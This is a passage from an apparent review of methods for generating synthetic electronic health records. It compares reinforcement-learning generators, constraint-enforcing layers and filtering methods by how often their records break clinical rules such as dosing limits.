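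Suppose the discriminator scores a record 0.7 when the expected score was 0.5, and the advantage after rescaling is 2. Making the record 10% more probable raises the quantity being maximized from 2 to 2.2. Making it 30% more probable also gives 2.2, so there is no gain from going beyond 10%, and a single unusually high score has a limited effect on the generator. For a record with an advantage of −2, the gain stops once its probability has fallen by 10%.

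Three smaller terms complete the training objective. One improves the reward predictions, one encourages variety, and one penalises average values that differ from those in the real data. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues tuned the weight of the last term to 0.2 for one dataset and zero for the other.

In a generative adversarial network, the discriminator gives the generator both a score and the direction in which to change each value. RLSyn's generator receives only the score. This makes learning less direct but lets designers add any other score that a program can compute, including a count of broken rules.

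PPO applies the advantage to the record as a whole, so if a record with one contradiction among a hundred plausible entries scores higher than expected, PPO makes the contradiction more probable along with the rest. Over many batches, other updates offset this, provided the discriminator detects contradictions and scores such records lower on average.

### RLSyn on two datasets

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues tested RLSyn on AI-READI, the small diabetes dataset, and on MIMIC-IV, a large collection of records from a Boston hospital. They turned AI-READI into 4,537 rows, each covering one day for one person, with 108 features from laboratory tests, heart tracings, diagnoses and wearable devices. The MIMIC-IV data had 180,746 hospital stays and 1,486 features, nearly all of them diagnoses. The researchers left out patients who died in hospital.

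The experiments compared RLSyn with EMR-WGAN, a generative adversarial network for medical records, and EHRDiff, a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a record through many small corrections. The results are averages over ten training runs.

| Measure | Dataset | RLSyn | EHRDiff | EMR-WGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (higher is better) | MIMIC-IV | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.764 |
| | AI-READI | 0.873 | 0.871 | 0.747 |
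| Error in single features (lower is better) | MIMIC-IV | 2.07 | 2.80 | 17.64 |
| | AI-READI | 13.35 | 16.44 | 77.06 |
| Error in correlations (lower is better) | MIMIC-IV | 8.88 | 7.85 | 11.85 |
| | AI-READI | 0.75 | 0.43 | 1.35 |
| Success of a privacy attack (0.5 is chance) | MIMIC-IV | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.498 |
| | AI-READI | 0.544 | 0.601 | 0.501 |

The usefulness score is the area under the curve (AUC) of a classifier trained on synthetic records and tested on real ones. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The classifier predicts death within a year for MIMIC-IV and identifies type 2 diabetes for AI-READI. The privacy attack uses the distances between a person's real record and the synthetic records to guess whether that person was in the generator's training data.

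RLSyn's records are as useful as those from the diffusion model, EHRDiff, and reveal less about the people in the small AI-READI dataset. A further test supports the suspicion that EHRDiff partly memorised that dataset. A classifier trained on real AI-READI records scored 0.870 on real records it had not seen and 0.868 on RLSyn's records, but 0.901 on EHRDiff's, which were suspiciously easy to classify.

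The evidence that RLSyn generates more realistic records is mixed. RLSyn leads EHRDiff by about 3 points on single features in AI-READI, less than the reported spreads of 8 points for RLSyn and 11 for EHRDiff. EHRDiff reproduces correlations better in both datasets, which matters more than single-feature realism for rules that connect one field with another.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues didn't count violations of any clinical rule, although their data would have allowed it. AI-READI has separate yes-or-no features for a normal and an abnormal heart tracing, and RLSyn sets a probability for each feature, then draws them independently. If it gives "normal" 60% and "abnormal" 30% for the same random numbers, 18% of the records drawn from those probabilities will have both. The generator can avoid this by pushing its probabilities close to 0 or 1, but nothing forces it to. The dataset also lists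 albumin, globulin and the ratio of the two, so a program could check whether the ratio is correct in every record.

A dosing rule would have had nothing to act on, since neither dataset, as they prepared it, contains a drug or a dose.

### Rewards for the parts of a record

Ilaty and colleagues designed *DISCO-TAB* for clinical validity. Four discriminators evaluate its language model's output at the level of the token, clause, feature pair and whole row. A program chooses the feature pairs before training, in a phase called automated constraint discovery.

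The program measures how strongly each pair of columns in the real data is associated. It uses Pearson correlation for two numerical columns, Cramér's V for two categorical columns and the correlation ratio for one of each. It then drops all pairs below a threshold and keeps the strongest of the rest. For each remaining pair, such as age and a chronic disease, a small network takes the language model's internal representation of the two values as input and classifies whether they look like a real combination.

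The method used by Ilaty and colleagues finds associations between pairs of features, which are a poor guide to rules. Suppose half the patients in a dataset are women and 2% of all patients, all of them women, are pregnant. Cramér's V for sex and pregnancy is only about 0.14, because most women aren't pregnant. A threshold of 0.3 would discard the pair, even though the rule that men aren't pregnant has no exceptions. A maximum dose doesn't show up as a pair, and a limit on a 24-hour total involves many entries. Ilaty and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss interactions among three or more features, for example between treatment, other illnesses and outcome.

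PPO works here much as in RLSyn, except that each token is a separate action and all of them get the same reward at the end. The program can still trace an error to its source because it predicts the final reward again before each token. For example, suppose it predicts 0.80 after "Gender is Male", and the final reward is 0.70 because the next clause is "Pregnancy is Yes". The token "Yes" then gets an advantage of −0.10. If the prediction drops to 0.70 right after that token, the later tokens get an advantage of about zero, so they are not penalized for the error. This depends on accurate predictions and on a discriminator that detects the contradiction.

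Two other parts of the training can work against compliance. The first is a penalty for moving too far from the language model that training started from. This penalty prevents the generator from producing nonsense that scores well, but it also pulls it back towards any mistakes the original model makes.

The other is the bonus for rare diagnoses, which multiplies the reward by this weight:

**W = 1 + α · max(0, log( N / (n · K) ))**

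N is the number of real records, n is the number with the given diagnosis, K is the number of possible diagnoses, and α sets the strength of the bonus. For a diagnosis found in 10% of records, with two possible diagnoses and α = 1, W is about 2.6 if the logarithm is natural. A record with this rare diagnosis that scores 0.5 then receives a reward of 1.3, while a perfect record with the common diagnosis receives 1. The generator produces more rare cases, as intended, but it can get a higher reward for a flawed rare record than for a perfect common one.

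### One record in eight fails a check

Ilaty and colleagues tested *DISCO-TAB* on nine datasets, six of them medical. They trained classifiers on the synthetic records and tested them on real ones, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. On a heart failure dataset with 299 patients, *DISCO-TAB* scored 1.000, against 0.877 for the best of seven other generators. On liver disorders, it scored 0.990 against 0.608. It did worse than six of the seven on diabetes, the largest medical dataset, scoring 0.865 against 0.969 for the commercial system MostlyAI.

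They also report something close to a violation rate. Their Factuality score is the share of synthetic rows that pass every logical check, such as a mother being older than her child. A second score, Integrity, is the share of rows that keep a minimum distance from every real record. For both scores, the table shows the share of rows that fail.

| Generator | Rows failing at least one check | Rows too close to a real record |
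|---|---|---|
| *DISCO-TAB* | 12.5% | 77.0% |
| MostlyAI | 0.07% | 0.3% |
| TAEGAN, an adversarial network | 0% | 0% |
| TabDDPM, a diffusion model | 80.2% | 0% |

The generator built to enforce clinical logic breaks the checks far more often than two competitors that lack its four discriminators. Ilaty and colleagues don't list the checks, name any dosing rule among them, or say which datasets the figures cover. The 12.5% is therefore a rate per row for unknown rules, and is of little use for estimating how often such a generator would write an excessive dose.

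The paper attributes the low Integrity score to the generator's close adherence to the real distribution, and argues that a synthetic patient must be plausible before being novel. Copying real records would produce the same score. It could also help explain the perfect result on heart failure, if the generator was trained on the real records used for the test. The abstract claims resistance to membership inference attacks, but the paper reports only distances to the nearest real record, which aren't enough to show whether the generator resists such attacks.

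Ilaty and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Without reinforcement learning and discriminators, the language model reached 63% of the full system's average F1 score. Removing the whole-row discriminator lowered the average F1 score by 8.9%, and removing the clause discriminator lowered it by 4%. They didn't repeat the logical checks on these reduced versions, so it's unclear which discriminator, if any, prevents contradictions.

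### Rewards for a chosen analysis

*SynRL* was an early attempt, from 2024, to reward usefulness directly. It starts from a trained generator of clinical trial records and shows it one real record at a time. The generator writes a synthetic counterpart and receives this reward:

**reward = usefulness − distance from the real record**

A record's usefulness is its estimated contribution to a prediction the user cares about, such as whether a patient dies or has an adverse event. The estimate is based on the Shapley value, which is the average change in a prediction model's accuracy when the record is added to its training data.

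The experiments covered four cancer trial datasets of 310 to 5,619 patients. The AUC for treatment response in lung cancer rose from 0.54 to 0.58, compared with 0.88 for a model trained on real data. The AUC for death after CAR-T cell therapy rose from 0.65 to 0.67. Both gains were smaller than the spreads in the results. In the smallest dataset, on melanoma, the error in predicting breathing rate fell more clearly, from 6.25 to 4.99. The realism of the generated records hardly changed.

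*SynRL* does not count rule violations, and its limitations section names a dosing-related rule that the system cannot handle, a limit on the number of medications per visit. The paper suggests adding any measurable constraint to the reward, but the distance term would then conflict with the constraint. For example, if the real record shows 400 mg of a drug with a 100 mg maximum, a synthetic record with 100 mg obeys the rule but loses reward for differing from the original.

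Jackson, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Guided Generation Improves the Scientific Utility of Synthetic Biomedical Data*, tested adding a reward to RLSyn. To show why one might be needed, they first trained RLSyn on 27,594 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-III, an older collection from the same Boston hospital. They then fitted a standard regression model to the real and synthetic records to predict death from signs such as oxygen saturation and creatinine. The synthetic records closely matched the real ones on single features and on correlations, but the regression coefficients from the two datasets had a correlation of only 0.054, so the synthetic data gave almost no information about which signs predict death.

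The extended version, RLSyn+Reg, compares two probabilities of death for every synthetic patient, the one the generator used to decide whether the patient dies and the one from a regression model fitted to real data. The difference is squared and subtracted from the reward:

**reward = realism score − λ · (generator's probability − regression's probability)²**

If the generator assigns a patient a 40% risk and the regression model assigns 70%, the penalty is 0.09 times λ. The penalty starts partway through training and increases gradually.

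The correlation between coefficients rose to 0.600. The AUC for predicting death in real patients rose from 0.765 to 0.835, compared with 0.851 for a model trained on real data. In a test on 54,452 responses to a US population survey, the correlation between coefficients rose less, from 0.160 to 0.376. The success rate of a privacy attack stayed at chance level. Realism fell slightly on the hospital data, and the error in single features doubled from a low level on the survey data.

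Jackson and colleagues also prove that the two sets of coefficients would be identical if the generator's probabilities matched the regression exactly and the synthetic patients varied enough. The gap between that result and 0.600 illustrates a risk of enforcing rules through rewards, since training may never reach the optimum even when the reward has the right one.

They counted no violations, and their data contain treatments only as yes-or-no entries, such as whether a patient received a vasopressor. But the design would also work for dosing. The generator sets a probability for every value before drawing it, so a designer could penalise the probability of an excessive dose instead of waiting for one to appear in a batch.

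### Continuing a real patient's history

Rules about dose intervals and totals require records that extend over time, which two of the systems produce. *MediSim* (Theodorou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) fills gaps in real histories. The state is everything recorded so far, and the action is to add codes for diagnoses, procedures and medications to the current visit or to a new one. After ordinary training, the model trains further with a discriminator that rewards realistic additions.

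That stage raised the F1 score for predicting the codes of later visits only slightly, from 0.466 to 0.479 on intensive-care data and from 0.428 to 0.429 on a much larger outpatient dataset. Most of the system's lead over other methods comes from its architecture, which uses the codes already written for a visit to predict the rest. The system writes diagnoses first and medications last, an order that would suit a mask that blocks contraindicated medications.

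The main results measure predictions and the value of the completed records for training other models, but they do not count rule violations. One synthetic discharge note shows how such violations arise. It gave the wrong age and sex for the patient. Theodorou and colleagues explain that their representation of the patient included neither, so the model filled them in without that information.

*Reinforcement Learning over Patient Trajectories for Clinical Reasoning in EHR Foundation Models* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses ETHOS, a model that treats a patient's history as a string of tokens for medical events and the time between them. Given a history up to a hospital discharge, for example, the model generates several possible continuations. Each continuation receives a reward of 1 if it matches the patient's actual outcome, such as whether the patient was readmitted within 30 days,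 and 0 otherwise.

The training method compares continuations of the same history. If six out of eight are correct, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct continuation gets an advantage of about 0.58, and each wrong one gets about −1.73. Continuations that run out of space before the 30 days are over don't count, because Xiao and colleagues feared that forcing an answer would teach the model to skip events to reach the end sooner, leaving gaps in the synthetic history.

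With the better of two training methods, the AUC for readmission of a model with 9 million parameters rose from 0.739 to 0.752, which matched an untuned model with 56 million. These results concern prediction and include no count of violations.

The reward depends only on the outcome, so a continuation with an impossible series of treatments receives the full reward if the patient returns to hospital on time. If such errors are unrelated to readmission, they appear equally often in right and wrong continuations, and training does not change how common they are.

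### Why a faithful generator copies violations

Compliance affects a discriminator's score only where real and synthetic records differ in it. Suppose 2% of real records show a dose above the maximum. An ideal discriminator, trained on equal numbers of real and synthetic records, gives each kind of record a score equal to the share of such records that are real. The scores then depend on how often the generator writes an overdose:

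| Synthetic records with an overdose | Score with an overdose | Score without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.80 | 0.496 |
| 1% | 0.67 | 0.497 |
| 2% | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 4% | 0.33 | 0.505 |

Suppose 2% of the real records break a dosing rule by containing an overdose. A generator that produces overdoses less often than that gets a higher reward for producing more, until its rate also reaches 2%. The figure is hypothetical, and none of the six studies is known to report a violation rate for its training data. However, real hospital records do contain overdoses and typing errors, and clinicians depart from treatment guidelines.

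Real discriminators are weaker than the ideal one. They may miss a single wrong entry among 1,486 features. Training then gives the generator no signal to correct the error, and the generator may break the rule more often than hospitals do. In that case, the synthetic data contain *invented* violations as well as copied ones. The failed checks in *DISCO-TAB* may be invented violations, since Ilaty and colleagues describe the rules as immutable and real patients should hardly ever break them.

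In the example, subtracting 0.25 from the score of every record with an overdose reduces their share from 2% to about 0.7%. Only a penalty above roughly 0.5 removes the incentive to generate overdoses. Because RLSyn's realism score cannot exceed 1, a designer could choose a penalty so large that no gain in realism makes up for a violation. Even that wouldn't be a hard constraint, because the generator draws its values at random and can keep a small probability of a forbidden one.

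A mask would remove all overdoses from the synthetic data with little loss of realism, lowering the score of compliant records only from 0.5 to 0.495. The loss grows with the number of violations in the real data. If clinicians broke a guideline in 40% of real records, fully compliant synthetic records would score only 0.375, and the discriminator could identify many real records by their violations.

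Jackson and colleagues expect this conflict when a designer wants to remove an undesirable pattern that exists in the real data. They write that the discriminator would "actively work against" a reward for doing so. Their own added reward avoided the problem because it favored a relationship that the real data already contained. Its success is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that a compliance reward would work.

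### The case for keeping violations

Some users need the generated records to include constraint violations such as overdoses. Jackson and colleagues warn that synthetic data can mislead researchers if it weakens the link between a treatment and death, and removing overdoses can weaken that link.

In an invented example, 10,000 patients take a drug that can harm the liver. Liver damage occurs in 60 of the 200 patients who received more than the maximum dose and in 98 of the other 9,800. If the generator leaves out all overdoses, the rate of liver damage in the dataset falls from 1.58% to 1%, and a researcher can no longer see from the data that high doses are dangerous.

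Lowering the overdoses to the permitted maximum is worse. Suppose 300 patients were already on the maximum dose and three of them had liver damage. Adding the 200 altered patients, 60 of whom had liver damage, raises the rate from 1% to 12.6% (63 of 500) and makes the highest permitted dose look dangerous. To prevent this, the generator would have to rewrite everything that followed from the overdose.

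The same objection applies when the data will train a dosing policy. If the records contain no overdoses, the policy can't learn from them what an overdose does. It would need a separate limit to keep it from choosing doses that don't appear in the records.

The objection is much weaker for entries that describe nothing real. Researchers learn nothing about patients from a pregnant man or a misplaced decimal point, and such errors are useful only for testing data-cleaning software. Real overdoses are worth keeping, with a label so that users can filter them out. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about their penalty, whose weight a designer can set to suit the dataset's purpose.

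When violations stay in the data, the synthetic data's violation rate is hard to interpret on its own. A rate of 2% means the generator is copying faithfully if the real data also have 2%, but it means the generator is faulty if the real data have none. Researchers would need to publish both rates.

### No direct test of dosing limits

None of the six studies combines a generator trained by reinforcement learning, explicit dosing limits and a reported violation rate.

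| Generator | Source of the reward | Drugs and dosing rules | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLSyn | one discriminator | no drugs in the data | none |
| *DISCO-TAB* | four discriminators | no dosing rule named | 12.5% of rows, for unlisted rules |
| *SynRL* | a prediction chosen by the user, and closeness to a real record | cannot limit medications per visit | none |
| RLSyn+Reg | one discriminator and a regression model | some treatments, as yes or no | none |
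| MediSim | one discriminator | medication codes, no stated limits | none in the main results |
| ETHOS, tuned | the real patient's outcome | no dosing rule in the reward | none in the prediction results |

Such an experiment may exist outside these six studies. But the generators they describe vary in design, and none of their designers set out to control doses. Claims about how often this type of generator breaks dosing limits therefore have to rest on theory or on other kinds of systems.

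RLSyn+Reg at least shows that an added reward can move a generator a long way towards a measurable target. A direct test of a dosing penalty could apply the same method to records that give the amount and time of every dose. It would train one generator with the penalty and one without, then count violations per dose and per record in the real data and in each generator's output. A third generator with an action mask would show whether the penalty is needed.

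## Experiments that enforce rules on single generated records

Most of the generators in this section are generative adversarial networks, and none learned by reinforcement learning. Their methods for enforcing rules could still be attached to RLSyn or a similar generator, because they act on a finished record or on the last layer of the network that generates it. The experiments also report how often records break stated rules. The rules apply to one record at a time, and none of those named below limits a drug dose.

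### Choosing the best of several candidates

The simplest way to enforce a rule is rejection: generate a record, check it, and try again if it fails. This can take any number of attempts. Masud and Hasan (2026), in *Improving Clinical Validity in Synthetic Electronic Health Record Generation Using Best-of-N Sampling*, test a variant with a fixed budget:

1. The generator draws N candidate records.
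2. A checker gives each candidate one point for every kind of rule it breaks. There are four kinds, covering the coding of sex, physiological ranges, relations between values, and logical consistency.
3. The program keeps the candidate with the fewest points, even if that candidate still breaks a rule.

Let p be the probability that a random record from the generator satisfies every rule. One candidate fails with probability 1 − p. The draws are independent, so all N fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Therefore:

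**P(at least one valid candidate) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ**

If each candidate independently has a probability p = 0.3 of being valid, the chance that at least one of N = 5 candidates is valid is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The other 17% of records still contain a violation. With p = 0.001, even 100 candidates give only a 9.5% chance of a valid one, and reaching 99% would take about 4,600 candidates per record.

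The formula holds for any rule that a program can check, including a limit on the total dose in a trajectory. But p tends to fall as records get longer. If each of 100 steps has a 95% chance of complying, independently of the others, 0.6% of trajectories comply throughout, and the chance that at least one of 16 candidates does is 9%.

### Results on three clinical datasets

Masud and Hasan tried two generators. WGAN-GP is a basic adversarial network, and CTGAN is designed for tables that mix numbers and categories. The table shows the share of 500 generated records that broke at least one rule.

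| Dataset | Example of a rule | Generator | Random | Best of 16 | Best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke (5,110 patients) | nobody under 18 is married | WGAN-GP | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | | CTGAN | 45.2% | 0% | – |
| Diabetes (100,000) | nobody with diabetes reports excellent health | WGAN-GP | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | | CTGAN | 2.8% | 0% | – |
| Cardiovascular disease (68,599) | systolic pressure exceeds diastolic by more than 10 mmHg | WGAN-GP | 88.2% | 13.0% | 0% |
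| | | CTGAN | 2.2% | 0% | – |

The cardiovascular results fit the formula closely. Masud and Hasan estimated p at 0.12 for WGAN-GP. At that value, the formula predicts success in 87.1% of cases with 16 candidates, and they observed 87%.

Zero violations in 500 records is still consistent with a violation rate of up to 0.8% (the upper end of the 95% confidence interval), which would be 80 records in a dataset of 10,000. The formula gives a much lower estimate for CTGAN on the stroke data. Each candidate there passes with probability p of about 0.55, so all 16 would fail about three times in a million.

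### When selection fails

On the stroke data, WGAN-GP produced no valid record in 5,000 draws. Its probability of producing a valid record may not be exactly zero, but it is very likely below 0.1%, and no practical number of candidates would help. Drawing more candidates would also fail with a generator that had learned to write every dose in the wrong unit.

Part of the trouble on the cardiovascular data came from a small penalty for breaking rules, which Masud and Hasan had included when training WGAN-GP. When they retrained it without the penalty, none of its 500 records broke a rule, compared with 88.2% with the penalty. They conclude that the penalty made training unstable. Their uncertainty estimates don't account for variation between training runs, so some of the difference may be chance, but the result is a warning for anyone who plans to add a dosing penalty to a reward.

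Selection also helps only with rules included in the score. When Masud and Hasan removed the coding of sex from the score, violations in the best of 16 cardiovascular records rose from 11.0% to 53.5%.

Records that break no rules can still be useless for training a classifier. With 128 candidates, WGAN-GP's cardiovascular records were all valid, yet a classifier trained on them had an AUC of 0.50 on real patients, no better than guessing. CTGAN with 16 candidates reached 0.74. Masud and Hasan also credit selection with raising the AUC for WGAN-GP on the diabetes data from 0.58 to 0.71. This is hard to explain, since every WGAN-GP record for that dataset was already valid and the program had no basis for choosing among them. The gain may come from which 500 records it happened to draw.

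### How filtering distorts the data

Rejection removes more records from some groups of patients than from others. The effect on a group's share of the dataset is easy to work out:

**share after filtering = share before × (group's pass rate / overall pass rate)**

Suppose 500 of 10,000 generated patients have severe kidney disease, and the generator often gives them a drug they must not take. Only 40% of these patients' records pass the rule check, compared with 95% of the others. Removing the records that fail leaves 200 patients with kidney disease among 9,225, so their share drops from 5% to 2.2%.

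Best-of-N selection causes the same shift whenever it finds a valid candidate. A designer can prevent it by fixing the number of patients in each group and filtering within the groups. The kidney patients would then need 2.5 draws per valid record on average, and the others about 1.05. This restores the size of the kidney group but not the variety within it. If the generator makes most of its mistakes with the sickest patients, those who remain after filtering will be healthier on average than they should be.

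A bad rule distorts the data even when the generator is good. Some people with diabetes consider their health excellent, but the diabetes rule removes all such records. Masud and Hasan describe the rule as a heuristic for that dataset and say that clinicians should validate it.

They also warn that selection may bring synthetic records closer to real ones, which could endanger privacy. Every cardiovascular record from CTGAN with selection was closer to a real record than 99% of a randomly sampled baseline. That baseline was probably WGAN-GP's records, which had an average distance of about 26. It cannot have been CTGAN's unfiltered output, because selection reduced CTGAN's average distance only from 3.58 to 3.18. Most of the closeness therefore comes from the better generator.

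### Building the rules into the generator

In *Beyond the Convexity Assumption*, Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025) add a final layer to the generator, called the Disjunctive Refinement Layer, that corrects every record before the network outputs it. A user writes each rule as one or more linear inequalities joined by "or". Because the inequalities are linear, a rule can multiply fields by fixed numbers and add them, but it cannot multiply one field by another.

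The three rules below apply to an invented drug that comes in 50 mg tablets. Patients may split tablets only for the part of a dose above 50 mg. Kidney function is measured by glomerular filtration rate, and a lower rate means worse function.

- The dose is between 0 and 100 mg.
- The dose is 0 mg, *or* it is at least 50 mg.
- Kidney function is at least 30, *or* the dose is 0 mg.

The third is a contraindication: if kidney function is below 30, the patient gets nothing. Without "or", a user could not express it.

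Before training, the program puts the fields in order and works backwards from the last one. It computes which values of the earlier fields leave the last field at least one permitted value, and adds these conditions as new rules. With kidney function first and the dose second, it adds no rules, because 0 mg is always permitted. If a trial also required at least 50 mg for every participant, the program would add a rule that kidney function must be at least 30. It also detects rules that contradict each other.

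For each record, the layer then goes through the fields in order. It keeps a permitted value and replaces any other with the nearest permitted one:

| Kidney function | Proposed dose | Permitted doses | Dose written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70 mg | 0 mg, or 50 to 100 mg | 70 mg |
| 60 | 20 mg | 0 mg, or 50 to 100 mg | 0 mg |
| 60 | 30 mg | 0 mg, or 50 to 100 mg | 50 mg |
| 60 | 130 mg | 0 mg, or 50 to 100 mg | 100 mg |
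| 25 | 80 mg | 0 mg | 0 mg |

Stoian and Giunchiglia prove that the result always satisfies every rule, provided the rules don't contradict each other. The order of the fields affects which values the layer changes. If the dose came first, the layer would keep the last patient's dose at 80 mg and raise the kidney function from 25 to 30 to fit it. The record would be valid, but it would misstate the patient's kidney function.

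The layer is active during training, so the generator learns from the corrected records. An adversarial network needs the layer to pass gradients back to the generator, and this one does. RLSyn would not need these gradients, because its discriminator could score the corrected record.

Many dosing rules are linear, including a limit in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Other rules are nonlinear, such as the check on the ratio of albumin to globulin, which would require multiplying two fields.

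### Violations and usefulness with the layer

Stoian and Giunchiglia tested five generators on five datasets, one of them clinical. The clinical dataset covers cervical cancer risk and has about 1,000 training records and 12 rules. One rule, for example, is that anyone who smokes any cigarettes must be listed as a smoker. The researchers wrote the rules themselves and kept only those that all the real records obey, so the generators could not have copied any violations from the real records.

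| Generator | Records that break a rule | AUC, unfiltered | AUC, rejection | AUC, layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN | 44.7% | 0.814 | 0.570 | 0.885 |
| TableGAN | 61.2% | 0.802 | 0.682 | 0.742 |
| CTGAN | 78.5% | 0.914 | 0.515 | 0.955 |
| TVAE | 16.9% | 0.858 | 0.522 | 0.926 |
| GOGGLE | 60.3% | 0.549 | 0.571 | 0.758 |

With the layer, no generator broke any rule. The AUC on real patients improved for four of the five generators. Across all four classification datasets, it improved in 17 of 20 cases. The comparison slightly favours the layer, because the researchers tried three orderings of the fields for each generator and reported the best.

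Only 16.9% of TVAE's records broke the rules, but rejecting them had a surprisingly large effect, cutting the AUC almost to the level of guessing. Stoian and Giunchiglia show that rejection can change the distribution of the records. It may have removed many of the rare positive cases here, but they don't test this explanation.

An older version of the layer, which handles linear rules without "or", left violations in 8.4% to 55.7% of the cervical cancer records. A contraindication rule needs an "or", so the older layer could not have enforced one. The language model GReaT did worst, with violations in 98% of its records. Stoian and Giunchiglia suspect that 1,000 records are too few for a language model to learn from, which is discouraging for small trials. On two larger datasets, GReaT broke rules in only about 1% of records.

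### Records on the edge of the permitted range

Like other kinds of projection, the layer makes values collect at the edge of the permitted range. *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary* (Upreti and Belle, 2026) shows how severe this can get, using the older layer on taxi trips and chemical data. In the taxi data, drop-off must come after pick-up. The time between the two is the rule's *margin*, and a realistic dataset has to keep it positive and reproduce its distribution.

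Trouble arises when the margin is tiny compared with the values themselves. Upreti and Belle measure this by a ratio:

**R = spread of the values / spread of the margin**

Both spreads are standard deviations, and the ratio uses the field in the rule with the largest spread. When R is large, the discriminator can't detect whether the margin is right, so the generator never learns it and often breaks the rule. In such cases, the layer pushed nearly every record onto the boundary during training. All the records were valid and each column looked realistic by itself, but the margins had collapsed to almost a single value.

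A rule about the interval between doses could easily have this problem. Suppose a generator dates two doses within a year, with a standard deviation of 2,400 hours. The gap must be at least 6 hours, and the time beyond that minimum varies by about 2 hours. R is then 1,200, and in nearly every record the layer might put the second dose exactly 6 hours after the first. Every record would comply, but hospital wards don't give doses at such exact intervals.

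Upreti and Belle avoid the boundary by generating the first value and a positive gap, then adding them to get the second value. In the example, the second time would be the first time plus 6 hours plus the gap, so it could not break the rule. On four datasets with large R, this made the margins match the real ones up to 25 times more closely than the layer did. The method works less well for values with only a few levels, such as a number of tablets, and they keep the layer for those.

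### Repairing finished records

A data owner may have a finished synthetic table but no access to the generator. Zhao, Guan and Liu (2026) repair such tables in *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents*. Language models propose rules, a program checks them against the real data, and another program corrects the synthetic records. The repaired tables showed no violations of the rules that had been kept and could be applied. The data's usefulness improved on four of seven datasets and fell by at most 0.042 on the others.

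One repair can undo another. Suppose a record lists nine 500 mg tablets, a total of 4,000 mg and a weight of 60 kg, and the limit is 60 mg per kg. If the program first lowers the total to the limit of 3,600 mg and then recalculates it from the tablets, the result is 4,500 mg, which is over the limit again. Zhao and colleagues therefore fix equations first and leave the fields involved unchanged afterwards. In this example, only the weight could still change, so the program would raise it to 75 kg to meet the limit. To prevent this, a dosing rule needs a list of fields, such as weight, that no repair may change.

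The check against real data accepts a rule if at most 0.5% of the real records break it. If 0.4% of real patients received an overdose, the check would accept the dosing limit, and the program would correct every overdose in the synthetic data, including those that a researcher might want to study.

### Guarantee, cost and distortion

| Method | Guarantee | Computing cost | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
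| Rejection | every record it returns is valid, but it may never return one | 1/p draws per record on average | groups with many violations shrink |
| Best of N | none; a share (1 − p)ᴺ of records still contain violations | N draws per record | as for rejection, plus the remaining violations |
| Built-in layer | every record is valid if the rules are linear and consistent | one draw and a correction | values collect at the limits; the order decides which fields change |

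Rejection, selection and the layer all deal only with rules that someone has written down.

Rejection can be faster than selection. On the cardiovascular data, rejection took 6.0 milliseconds per valid record, against 10.8 for selecting the best of 16 and 63.8 for the best of 128, because rejection stops at the first valid record. However, its running time is hard to predict. On a dataset of house prices, where every unfiltered record broke a rule, Stoian and Giunchiglia got no valid records from rejection in 24 hours. Generating 1,000 cervical cancer records took an average of 0.08 seconds without enforcement, 0.13 with the layer and 0.83 with rejection.

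*JANUS* (2026) presents another generator with built-in rules. Its computation grows with the number of fields instead of with 1/p, which matters most for strict rules, where p is small. For a rule that 98% of records already satisfy, rejection needs barely more than one draw and changes the output little, so a special layer is hardly worth adding.

### Valid records with the wrong relationships

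Even if every record obeys every rule, a dataset can misrepresent how one thing affects another. Researchers can rarely check this in hospital data, because nobody knows the true causes. *PRIME-CVD* (2026) provides a dataset with known causes. It simulates 50,000 adults at risk of heart disease from a graph of causes and effects, using numbers from Australian public statistics and published research.

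Kuo, Gallego and Jorm (2026), in *Synthetic but Not Realistic*, trained four generators on this cohort. All four keep numbers within their ranges and assign exactly one category per field, and they reproduced the overall distributions. They were also penalised for getting the correlations wrong.

They then fitted a risk model to each synthetic dataset and tested it on the original cohort. If predicted and observed risks agree, a line fitted through them has a slope of 1, and the calibration error is how far the slope is from 1. They calculated this error separately for five groups, from the most to the least disadvantaged areas. They also used an algorithm to recover a causal graph from each dataset and compared it with the reference graph.

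| Training data | Calibration error across the five groups | Differences from the reference graph | Recovered links that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cohort | 0.04 to 0.08 | – | – |
| WGAN-GP | 0.15 to 0.35 | 18 | 41% |
| WGAN-GP with a learned input | 0.58 to 0.99 | 26 | 30% |
| Diffusion model | 0.22 to 0.80 | 32 | 29% |
| Masked model | 0.04 to 0.45 | 16 | 46% |

The figures for the graphs are medians over 20 runs. Even for the best generator, more than half of the recovered links were spurious. Averages can hide such problems. WGAN-GP's calibration error for the whole population was 0.048, slightly lower than the original cohort's 0.065, but its error was higher than the original's in all five groups.

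Kuo and colleagues used a single simulated dataset and enforced only format rules. They didn't compare the same generator with and without enforcement, so the rules may not have caused the errors. The experiment still shows that generated data can have valid values and realistic distributions without preserving causal relationships.

A dosing rule would repair at most one relationship. In the example of the invented drug, the layer correctly sets the dose to 0 mg for the patient with a kidney function of 25. A doctor would probably have prescribed a different drug, but the layer doesn't add one. Unless the generator happened to include another drug, the record shows a sick patient who received no treatment.

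## Experiments that limit drug exposure in generated patient histories

The rules in the previous experiments cover one record at a time. Drug exposure, the amount of a drug in a patient's body, also depends on earlier doses, so a limit on it has to cover the whole history. *Admissible Diffusion for Multimodal Interventional Trajectories* (Han, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) tested such a limit on simulated cancer patients. Its generator, ADMIT, is a diffusion model that was not trained by reinforcement learning, but it builds a history in stages, so a rule can be applied to each new state before the model generates the next one.

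### How exposure builds up

ADMIT's formula for exposure needs only the doses:

**Cₜ₊₁ = λCₜ + Aₜ**

Cₜ is the exposure at step t, Aₜ is the dose, and λ is the share of the drug that remains from one step to the next. In the tumour simulator that Han and colleagues used, λ is about 0.78, so the body clears about 22% of the drug at each step.

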